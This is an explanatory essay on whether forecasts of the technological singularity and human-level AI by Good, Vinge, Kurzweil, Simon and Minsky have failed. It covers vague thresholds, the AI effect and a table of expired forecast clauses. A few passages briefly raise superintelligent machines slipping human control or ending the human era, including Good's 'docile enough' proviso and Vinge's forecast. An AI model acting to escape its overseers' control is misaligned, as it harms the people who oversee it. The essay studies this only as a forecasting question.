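# Moving goalposts and the AI effect in judging whether singularity forecasts failed

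## What was forecast and why the verdict is disputed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over invention and changes the world in ways nobody could have foreseen. Mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists have predicted it since around 1960. Several of them gave dates, some of which have passed with people still running the world. Whether those forecasts failed is disputed because the forecasters meant different things by "singularity", many of them left the threshold for success vague, and the common idea of an intelligent machine has changed as machines have improved.

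### Good's argument

Discussions of singularity forecasts usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would in turn be better designers. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

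Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that outdoes everyone at nine-tenths of intellectual work but does badly at the rest is not ultraintelligent, because Good wrote "all". Yet the explosion requires only that machines be very good at designing machines, so in principle a system could start it without meeting the definition.

Good also responded to the view that machines would stop at the human level. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

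The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. His argument has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. An opponent might deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence", or that anyone can compare it across different systems, in which case "more intelligent than" has no definite meaning. Or the machines might be able to build better successors but never do so, because of a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Chalmers called such obstacles defeaters and made his conclusion conditional on none of them occurring.

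Good's argument is conditional and gives no date. He made a separate forecast, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, that it was more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Critics who point out that the year 2000 passed without one have answered the forecast but not the argument. Admirers of the argument sometimes forget that good reasoning about an intelligence explosion doesn't make the forecast date correct.

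### What people mean by "singularity"

Good did not use the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion he described. Chalmers recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted later uses of the term into schools. These categories are still helpful because the same events can meet one school's definition of a singularity but not another's.

For the intelligence-explosion school, the singularity is the runaway process that Good described. Chalmers treats this as the term's core meaning, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events. Thorstad (2024) instead describes the explosion as the cause of the singularity, which is a break in human history after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents.

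The event-horizon school treats the failure of prediction as the central feature of a singularity. It comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded" and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Besides computers themselves, he thought that large networks might "wake up", that links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or that biologists might improve the human brain. The route through human–computer teams makes it hard to say when the threshold has been crossed, because Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He plainly meant more than that by a singularity, but a reader who wanted to declare his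 forecast fulfilled early could cite the remark as support.

The accelerating-change school, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, emphasizes technical progress that keeps getting faster. This is close to the oldest recorded use of the term. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted the passage and thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

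"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, in which some quantity goes to infinity in a finite time, though hardly anyone would judge a forecast by whether that happened. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that machines as capable as people start doing the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), within which the number of doublings has no limit. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and considers it logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since faster thinking need not be better thinking. He also accepts that the laws of physics would stop it short of infinity.

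Ever-faster invention without a superhuman machine would support the accelerating-change school but not Good's forecast. The event-horizon sense is the hardest to grade because it concerns the limits of what people can predict. One would have to show that earlier models of the future had broken down, rather than been poor all along.

### AGI and the AI effect

More recent forecasts tend to refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, but people disagree about what counts as "roughly". Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists several proposed tests. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, would ask a machine to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would ask it to read the instructions for a piece of flat-pack furniture and direct a robot to assemble it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder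 of the AI company DeepMind, would ask it to turn $100,000 into $1 million. A system without a robot body might pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, and many people would fail Suleyman's. Definitions also differ on how capable the machine must be. For Chalmers, plain AI need only match an average human, a far lower bar than outperforming the best specialist in every field. Claims that AGI has arrived, and denials of them, often depend on which definition people use.

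AGI has had rival definitions from the start. The AI effect is the suspected tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People who invoke it usually cite one of three remarks, which have changed as people repeated them.

Pamela McCorduck gave the fullest description of the AI effect in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Writers often cite the second edition of 2004 for this sentence, as *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) does, but *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a chronology of sayings on this theme, dates it to 1979.

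Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that the slogan "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" came from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler wrote in his *CV* that what he had actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". That date rests on his own recollection, since O'Toole's earliest example of the corrected wording is from 2017. The correction changes the slogan from a claim about the name of a research field to one about intelligence itself. Tesler explained it as a remark on human vanity, saying that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they don't count anything a machine or an animal manages to do as intelligence.

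Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, supplied the third remark in 2002: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". Jennifer Kahn quoted it in *Wired* that March, along with his follow-up that people then call the thing just a computation. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quoted it again in May and used the phrase "the AI effect" for a repeated moving of the conceptual goalposts, so the name was in use by then at the latest. Some later writers credit the name to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. Caution seems wise, because a related saying, that nobody calls a thing AI once it works, is also attributed to him, and the earliest attribution that O'Toole could find dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

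Some of what is called the AI effect is harmless. O'Toole gives the example of programs for symbolic mathematics, which began as AI research and did so well that the subject became part of the study of algorithms. The label "artificial intelligence" was loose from the start. Bender (2026) calls it a marketing term even in its first use, when it covered the varied problems that McCarthy and three colleagues wanted a grant to work on. Reclassification is a problem for a forecast only when it changes what counts as intelligence, as in Tesler's version.

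Definitions of the effect can also build in a verdict. Krašovec defines it as denying AI's intelligence "even when it exhibits intelligent behaviour", which assumes that the behaviour was intelligent, the point the critics dispute. He defends that assumption for modern systems that learn from data. But he holds that the early rule-following programs were not intelligent, and the chorus of critics McCorduck described was complaining about programs of roughly that kind.

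### Two people looking at the same record

A skeptic says the forecast dates passed and the predicted event did not happen. A proponent replies that someone from 1965 or 1995 would call one of today's AI systems intelligent. Both could be true, because the skeptic is talking about whether an event happened by a certain year, while the proponent is talking about how an earlier observer would use the word "intelligent".

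Part of the dispute is over what the forecasters promised. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tallies failed predictions, counts Vinge's forecast as closed because he wrote "within thirty years" in 1993, and that period ended in 2023. But in the same essay Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, so his forecast has failed by the first statement but cannot yet be judged by the second. The site's verdict on Good is sounder, but it rests on the fact that no machine had matched general human intelligence by the end of the century, whereas Good had promised a machine that would far surpass it. Using the lower standard made no difference in 2000, since machines met neither, but it could change the verdict on a forecast that falls due when machines are close to human level.

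They also disagree about what machines have achieved, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best system scored about 5% on it in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. On a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Good's argument depends most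 on machines designing better machines, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

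In his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, learn by positive and negative reinforcement, handle ordinary language very well, translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. A proponent can argue that current systems fit much of this description. A skeptic can answer that Good was describing features of the machine, and that no system yet meets his definition, which requires it to far surpass any person in all intellectual activities.

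An observer from 1995 is less useful to the proponent than he seems, because the answer depends a good deal on whom one asks. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that year, in a passage that *Will AI Succeed?* reprints, that computers had already been thinking for 35 years. If Simon would call today's systems intelligent, he would only be extending to them a judgment he had long since made about much weaker ones. Other observers would call neither intelligent. In The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a critic accepts that computers keep performing feats that look like thought but insists that they are not thinking.

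The remaining dispute is over the standard for success, which can be raised or lowered. An article in *Prospect* gave both verdicts. It called AI a flop when measured against HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, but an outstanding success if AI is redefined as getting a machine to do what used to need a human mind. The article acknowledged that the second verdict required lower expectations. Optimists as well as skeptics discount what machines do. Good, who hoped for ultraintelligence, wrote in 1965 that a computer which beat a grandmaster by using a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory", and he proposed shuffling the pieces' starting positions to make memorized openings useless. He wrote this decades before a computer beat the world champion, so it is hard to accuse him of moving the goalposts, that is, of changing the standard for success after seeing the result.

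The AI effect matters less for Good's forecast than for most. Suppose critics remove chess from the list of intellectual activities once a machine masters it, then translation, then mathematical proof. The machine can already do these things, so removing them makes the rest of the list no harder. Critics could unfairly judge the forecast a failure only by adding new activities or raising the required level. The effect distorts verdicts when a forecaster promised something like "an intelligent machine" and left readers to decide afterward what would count as one.

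## How the forecasts were worded

The forecast "a machine far cleverer than any person by the year 2000" combines a capability with a date. The forecaster may also say how likely this is and what it will do to the world. Each separately checkable part is a clause, and some clauses of a forecast can be right while others are wrong. For example, the machine might arrive ten years late, or arrive on time and change very little. People who quote old forecasts tend to include only the capability and the date, and the parts they omit often contain the forecaster's hedges.

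Arithmetic is enough to determine whether a forecast's deadline has passed, but people can go on arguing long afterward about whether the predicted capability had arrived by then.

### Good's four dates

I. J. Good made at least four forecasts between 1958 and 1970, but critics of his timing usually cite only the twentieth-century forecast in his 1965 paper.

The earliest forecast comes from a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or from 1972 to about 1989. He did not say how likely the brain was to be developed within that range.

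His guess of 1972 to 1989 applied only if someone built the brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. The guess would be wrong if someone built the brain in 2040, but void if nobody had built it by 2058. Assuming that nobody built it by 1989, the guess can no longer come true, but his claim that someone will probably build it within the hundred years remains open until 2058.

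Good clearly meant more by "really useful" than the everyday sense, which a computer program arguably met in time. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a textbook's estimate that by 1986 a program called R1, which configured orders for new computers, was saving its owner $40 million a year. R1 did not, however, start the rapid change that Good expected. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", and that there would then be only a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

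In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route to the intelligence explosion. Engineers would first build a machine with the inborn intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money they could then match a human baby, and for a little more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that "all this" would come to pass in 1978, but gave no range for the date. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, which is about $500 million give or take a factor of ten.

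It isn't clear how much "all this" covers, because by that point in the essay he had also discussed the elimination of disease, mass unemployment, and a single machine oracle under the control of the United Nations. He was more careful about the explosion itself. In an endnote he defined "explosive" development as progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so a grader at least knows what to compare. He also described how he might be wrong. Machines might hit a ceiling and be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages, and quickly writing music and poetry, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

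Soon afterward, Good forecast that the machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He published this forecast in 1965 but had finished the paper's first draft in April 1963. The forecast is compatible with a best guess of 1978, because a person can think 1978 the most likely year and still see only slightly better than even odds that the machine will arrive by 2000. But in the same paper he expected that by about 1980 close teamwork between people and machines would produce feats impressive enough to attract large grants for further development. If those grants were still to come in 1980, the machine could hardly have been running since 1978. He seems to have moved his best guess later without saying so.

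"More probable than not" covers everything from 51% to near certainty. If Good meant 51%, the event not happening by 2000 counts only slightly against his judgment, but if he meant 95%, it counts heavily. His forecast that the machine would "transform society in an unimaginable way" is even harder to check, because nobody can specify unimaginable changes in advance.

The same paper also contains a forecast that anyone can check without a theory of intelligence. Good wrote that by 1980 large computers would "surely" have reached one billion pulses per second. The Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, so he was wrong by a factor of more than twelve.

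By 1970 Good had moved the date again, to "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004, according to Muehlhauser. The central date was about twenty years away in the lecture, sixteen in the 1962 essay and twenty-four in 1970, so the machine stayed roughly two decades away over twelve years. This looks bad for Good as a forecaster, but he didn't move the goalposts, because he announced the new date eight years before 1978 and didn't weaken the standard. A fair record still has to list all four forecasts, since a revision doesn't erase the earlier ones.

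### Vinge's two deadlines

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay gave two deadlines, thirty years and 2030. He added the second because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. A promise of "within thirty years" can be repeated forever, so Vinge named calendar years to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

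He offered the calendar years as the more precise version of his claim, which is a good reason to judge him by them. But they are also more lenient, so a skeptic may fairly record a separate thirty-year forecast with a 2023 deadline, if he records the other one too.

Vinge worded the thirty-year deadline in two ways. In the abstract, he wrote that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". In the body, he wrote that it would be created in that time. People could have the means without using them, so a grader could in principle judge the abstract's forecast correct and the body's wrong. Vinge probably saw little difference between the two, because he thought each advance brought such a large competitive advantage that a law against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

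How wrong a miss would make him depends on how surprised he would have been. It would be a serious mistake if he put 5% on dates outside the window, and a mild one if he put 30% on them. He also did not treat the event as certain. He described what people should expect to see if no singularity was coming: hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their work. The result would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress". This gave critics something to look for long before 2030, although he did not say how much the improvements had to slow.

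Seventeen years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) wrote that friends had been asking him whether the singularity was on schedule. He still thought it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future", and he kept the same dates. He also judged that computing hardware was following the path that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected.

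Vinge kept his dates, and this sentence is usually summarized as him standing by his forecast. But the rest of it is weaker than it looks. "Non-catastrophic" excludes futures in which, say, a nuclear war ends technical progress, so such a war in 2028 would not refute him. The most likely outcome also need not be more likely than not. If three outcomes have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first is the most likely but probably won't happen.

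Vinge also opened the 2010 notes with a stricter description of the capability. In 1993 he had written of "greater than human intelligence", but in 2010 he wrote of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". A system that beat people at most kinds of thinking but wrote poor novels might meet the 1993 description and would fail the 2010 one. Vinge died in 2024, so he can't clarify which description he would have accepted.

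### Kurzweil's two events

Ray Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, refer to different events. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which he and others usually give as 2029. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Kurzweil took passing to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, and this is what people mean when they say he forecast human-level AI by 2029.

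Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He set its date at 2045 based on projections of computing power. He estimated the capacity of all human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy that much computing, and that the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that sum. He concluded that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

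Kurzweil attached a number to the singularity, which Good and Vinge did not, but the number measures computing power. His critics doubt that computing power on that scale would transform human life. In 2045 a grader could find that the hardware had met the projection but that most people's lives had changed no more than they did in the preceding forty years. The forecast would then be right about computing power and wrong about human life, though people could still dispute the second judgment because there is no measure for "irreversibly transformed."

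Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and neither has passed. His forecast of human-level AI comes due in 2029 and his forecast of the singularity in 2045, so a critic who declares in January 2030 that the singularity has failed to appear will be fifteen years early. Many of his shorter-range predictions have already come due, and graders disagree sharply about how accurate they were.

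### Simon's "any work a man can do"

The most quoted prediction of early AI is Herbert Simon's statement that in twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Later writers commonly cite Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* instead, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985. The forecast failed either way, because machines could not do all the work a person can do by either deadline.

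The sentence comes from a passage in which Simon estimated what jobs people would have in twenty years. He used the economic principle of comparative advantage, according to which work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, but only twice as much digging. The machine is better at both, but as long as machines are scarce, more gets done if they keep the books and people dig. Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in work that involved handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. Overall, he thought they would be "somewhat less involved" in an organization's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

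Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon had human-level AI in mind at all. His doubt is reasonable, but comparative advantage doesn't by itself imply that there will be anything machines can't do, as the bookkeeping example shows. Simon also separated the two points, using the word "technologically" to introduce his claim about what machines could do and "economically" to introduce his claim about who would do the work. On the most natural reading, the claim about capability is as bold as critics take it to be, and it failed. But the context shows that Simon did not predict that people would run out of jobs, so critics who treat continued employment as his mistake are faulting him for a forecast he didn't make.

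Simon was bolder in a 1957 talk. He said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That phrase sets no clear deadline, but he also predicted in the talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The deadline passed in 1967, and a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. He also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", but he did not say how many critics had to accept it.

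### What Minsky said, and what he denied saying

The other famous failed forecast is attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. In November 1970, *Life* magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months. If Minsky said this, the forecast covered 1973 to 1978 and failed completely.

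Minsky denied the quotation, and the evidence Muehlhauser collected gives good reason to distrust Darrach. Two histories of AI report that Minsky issued a written rebuttal when the article appeared, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that nobody had ever demonstrated the robot for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

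Minsky may still have said something like it. He had a motive to deny a forecast that proved badly wrong, Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal, and the view was not very out of character. In the interview, Minsky recalled that at the time he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that estimate is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, but his own account of what he believed in 1970 is also weak evidence.

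In 1967 Minsky wrote that he was convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. The words "few" and "substantially" leave some room for argument, but hardly enough to save the forecast, because a defender would have to say that most of human intellect was within reach of the computers of 1997. Minsky's 1961 statement that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" is much safer, because a forecast that something *may* happen cannot fail.

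Simon and Minsky were also not typical. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Some of them may have been more hopeful ten years earlier, but no one ran such a survey at the height of the optimism.

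### Which clauses have closed

The table lists the main forecasts by clause. "Closed" means only that the stated time has run out.

| Forecast | Capability | Date | Probability | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | None given | None given | Closed |
| Good, 1959 | "Really useful" artificial brain | About 1972–1989, if within 100 years | "Odds on" for the 100 years | People need not work | Range closed; 100 years open to about 2058 |
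| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | None given | People shift toward maintaining the system | Closed |
| Good, 1962 | Machine that can design a better one | 1978 | "My guess" | Science advances faster than ever before | Closed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | End of 2000 | "More probable than not" | Society changes unimaginably | Closed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few compartments of intellect beyond machines | "Within a generation" | "Convinced" | None given | Closed on any ordinary reading |
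| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | None known | None known | Closed |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 (disputed) | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | None given | Powers become "incalculable" | Closed, if he said it |
| Vinge, 1993, abstract | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | None given | Human era ends "shortly after" | Date closed; consequence has no date |
| Vinge, 1993, calendar years | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside | Same as above | Open to the end of 2030 |
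| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | None given | None needed | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine intelligence a billion times all human intelligence | 2045 | None given | Human life irreversibly transformed | Open |

All of Good's date ranges have passed, and so have the dates Simon and Minsky gave. Most of the forecasts still open are by Vinge and Kurzweil, who wrote decades later. So it is wrong to say either that every singularity forecast has failed or that it is too early to judge any of them. The dates alone don't show whether today's systems already satisfy any of the capability clauses.

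### A forecast with a number in it

In the same period, *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted the size of the human population, which had nothing to do with AI, and the prediction indisputably failed.

The three worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his coauthors proposed that people are different: they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can produce better technology and grow faster still. If growth per person is proportional to the population N, then total growth is proportional to N². The equation dN/dt = cN² has the solution N = 1/(c(t₀ − t)), which goes to infinity when the year t reaches t₀. They allowed the exponent to vary slightly and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world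 population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fit was good, with a typical deviation of about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the time left before 2026.87 halves. The formula therefore has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and Von Foerster and colleagues used that word.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" chose its exact day as a joke. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper also assured readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death, because "they will be squeezed to death". The joke had a serious purpose, which was to stir up the debate about population control, and the paper did claim that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years.

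For the start of 2025 the formula gives 96 billion people. For the middle of that year it gives 131 billion:

1.79 × 10¹¹ / (1.37)^0.99 ≈ 1.31 × 10¹¹

United Nations estimates put the real population in 2025 at about 8.2 billion, so the formula was too high by a factor of 16. Moving doomsday to the latest date within the margin of error, in 2032, and leaving the rest of the formula alone still gives about 27 billion for mid-2025, more than three times the real figure. The formula can be tested before 2032 because it predicts a population for every year until doomsday, when the population would become infinite.

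The condition in the article's subtitle does not excuse the failed forecast. Under that condition, the number of people becomes infinite only if it keeps growing as it had over the previous two thousand years, and growth did slow. But every extrapolation assumes that its trend continues, so if this excuse worked, no extrapolation could ever be wrong. The authors also wrote that they were confident that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

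Someone who graded the formula in mid-1995, 35 years after publication, would have called it a remarkable success, because it gave 5.9 billion people and the real population was between 5.7 and 5.8 billion. For 2010 it gave 11 billion, but the real figure was about 7 billion. A forecast of explosive growth can match the facts for decades and still be wrong about the explosion, because most of the predicted growth comes at the very end.

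### Where the wording leaves room

It is clear what von Foerster meant by a person, but the forecasts about machines are vague in four places, and each causes a different problem.

The worst problem with the wording is the undefined threshold. "Really useful", "substantially solved" and "greater than human intelligence" can all be made stricter or looser after the fact, and people on both sides can do this honestly because the forecaster never defined the threshold. Forecasters could have been specific, as Alan Turing was when he included a percentage and a number of minutes in his 1950 forecast for the year 2000. Good's "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" is better than most, though it doesn't specify how far.

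Relative dates cause less confusion. Readers can convert "within thirty years" into a calendar year if they know when the forecaster wrote it. They get the year wrong only when a later edition or a careless citation shifts the starting point, as with Simon's sentence. "Within our lifetime" is vaguer. Minsky was 33 when he used the phrase and died in 2016, but a student in the audience might live into the 2030s.

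When a forecaster doesn't state a probability, we can't tell how wrong the forecast was, even if everyone agrees that the event did not happen. Good's "my guess" of 1978 sounds much less confident than Minsky's "convinced", but any probability assigned to either would be invented. Critics read such phrases as firm promises, and admirers read them as speculation.

People can agree that a machine has superhuman intelligence and still dispute whether a forecast came true if the forecast doesn't say how to measure the consequence it predicts. Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence became possible. That could mean that people die out, lose control of their governments, or merely stop making the important discoveries. Those events could happen decades apart, and some might never happen.

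## Why a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine does it

The AI effect can change the verdict on a forecast that left its threshold undefined. On the usual account, people name a task they think takes intelligence, and somebody builds a machine that does it. Once the method becomes well understood, or the machine becomes so common that nobody thinks about it, people describe the task as computation or ordinary software and look for another task that would show real intelligence.

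A proxy test is a task that people treat as a sign of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Chess was one, because people thought that a machine that played it well would need abilities it could use elsewhere. They couldn't find out whether that was true until somebody built such a machine.

### Chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, anticipated this problem in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that people generally think skilful play requires thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

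Early AI researchers had a reason to expect that a machine that played chess well would think. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so the next three moves by each side can be played in about 700 million ways (30⁶). Human masters cope by examining a few promising lines and judging them well, and a machine seemed likely to need the same kind of judgment. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter went further, guessing that a program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry.

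In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, although it could not play checkers. It worked through possible moves, replies and counter-replies, scored the resulting positions for things like material and king safety, and chose the move that left it best off against the strongest reply. It examined about 200 million positions a second and used chess knowledge that its programmers and several grandmasters had put in by hand.

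Hofstadter had changed his mind the year before, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won one game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told *The New York Times*. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a wider shift in which chess, previously a proxy for thinking, suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue. The article also credits Hofstadter with the view that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to keep humanity distinct. His own change of mind seems to fit that description, though he explained it as having learned something about chess.

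The chess case doesn't follow the usual steps exactly. Shannon had already described the search method in 1950, so no great mystery remained in 1997. People learned then that the method was sufficient if the machine ran it fast enough. Not everyone wrote off the game, either. John McCarthy compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient, and complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies. He thought chess could still teach researchers about thought, but that the builders had concentrated on winning.

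### Speech recognition and other tools

Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that many people used to consider speech recognition AI, but that once it worked well in phones and smart speakers, the public could treat it as simply a tool. He quotes a folk definition of AI as a computer doing what "we used to think only a human could do", which assumes that people change their minds about which tasks require a human. Hawley also describes relabeling in the other direction. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries, mostly without calling it AI, but the boom in machine learning has led people to apply that name to the same techniques.

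*Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) uses a November 2023 survey of 1,527 American adults to illustrate the AI effect. Only 31% considered navigation apps to be AI, 38% said so of translation tools and 39% of spelling and grammar checkers, against 61% for chatbots. But a single poll can't show that anyone changed their mind, since many of these people may never have called a navigation app AI. Familiarity doesn't explain the pattern very well either. The high-scoring technologies all talk, but virtual assistants (60%) had been on phones for over a decade, while hardly anyone has met a talking humanoid robot (58%).

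### Rival explanations

Rodney Brooks's remark about magic suggests that a feat stops looking intelligent because people learn how it works. Hawley tested this more or less by accident when he rebuilt the calculations of a small neural network in a spreadsheet. He had grown fond of the network, which learned to add binary numbers. His enthusiasm dropped somewhat, but mostly because the work was tedious, and it returned when he showed the program to students two years later. Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?* describes research that also fits the explanation poorly. The more people saw of a robot drawing, the more creative they judged it, although it was only reproducing pictures by a human artist. However, watching the robot draw isn't the same as knowing how it works.

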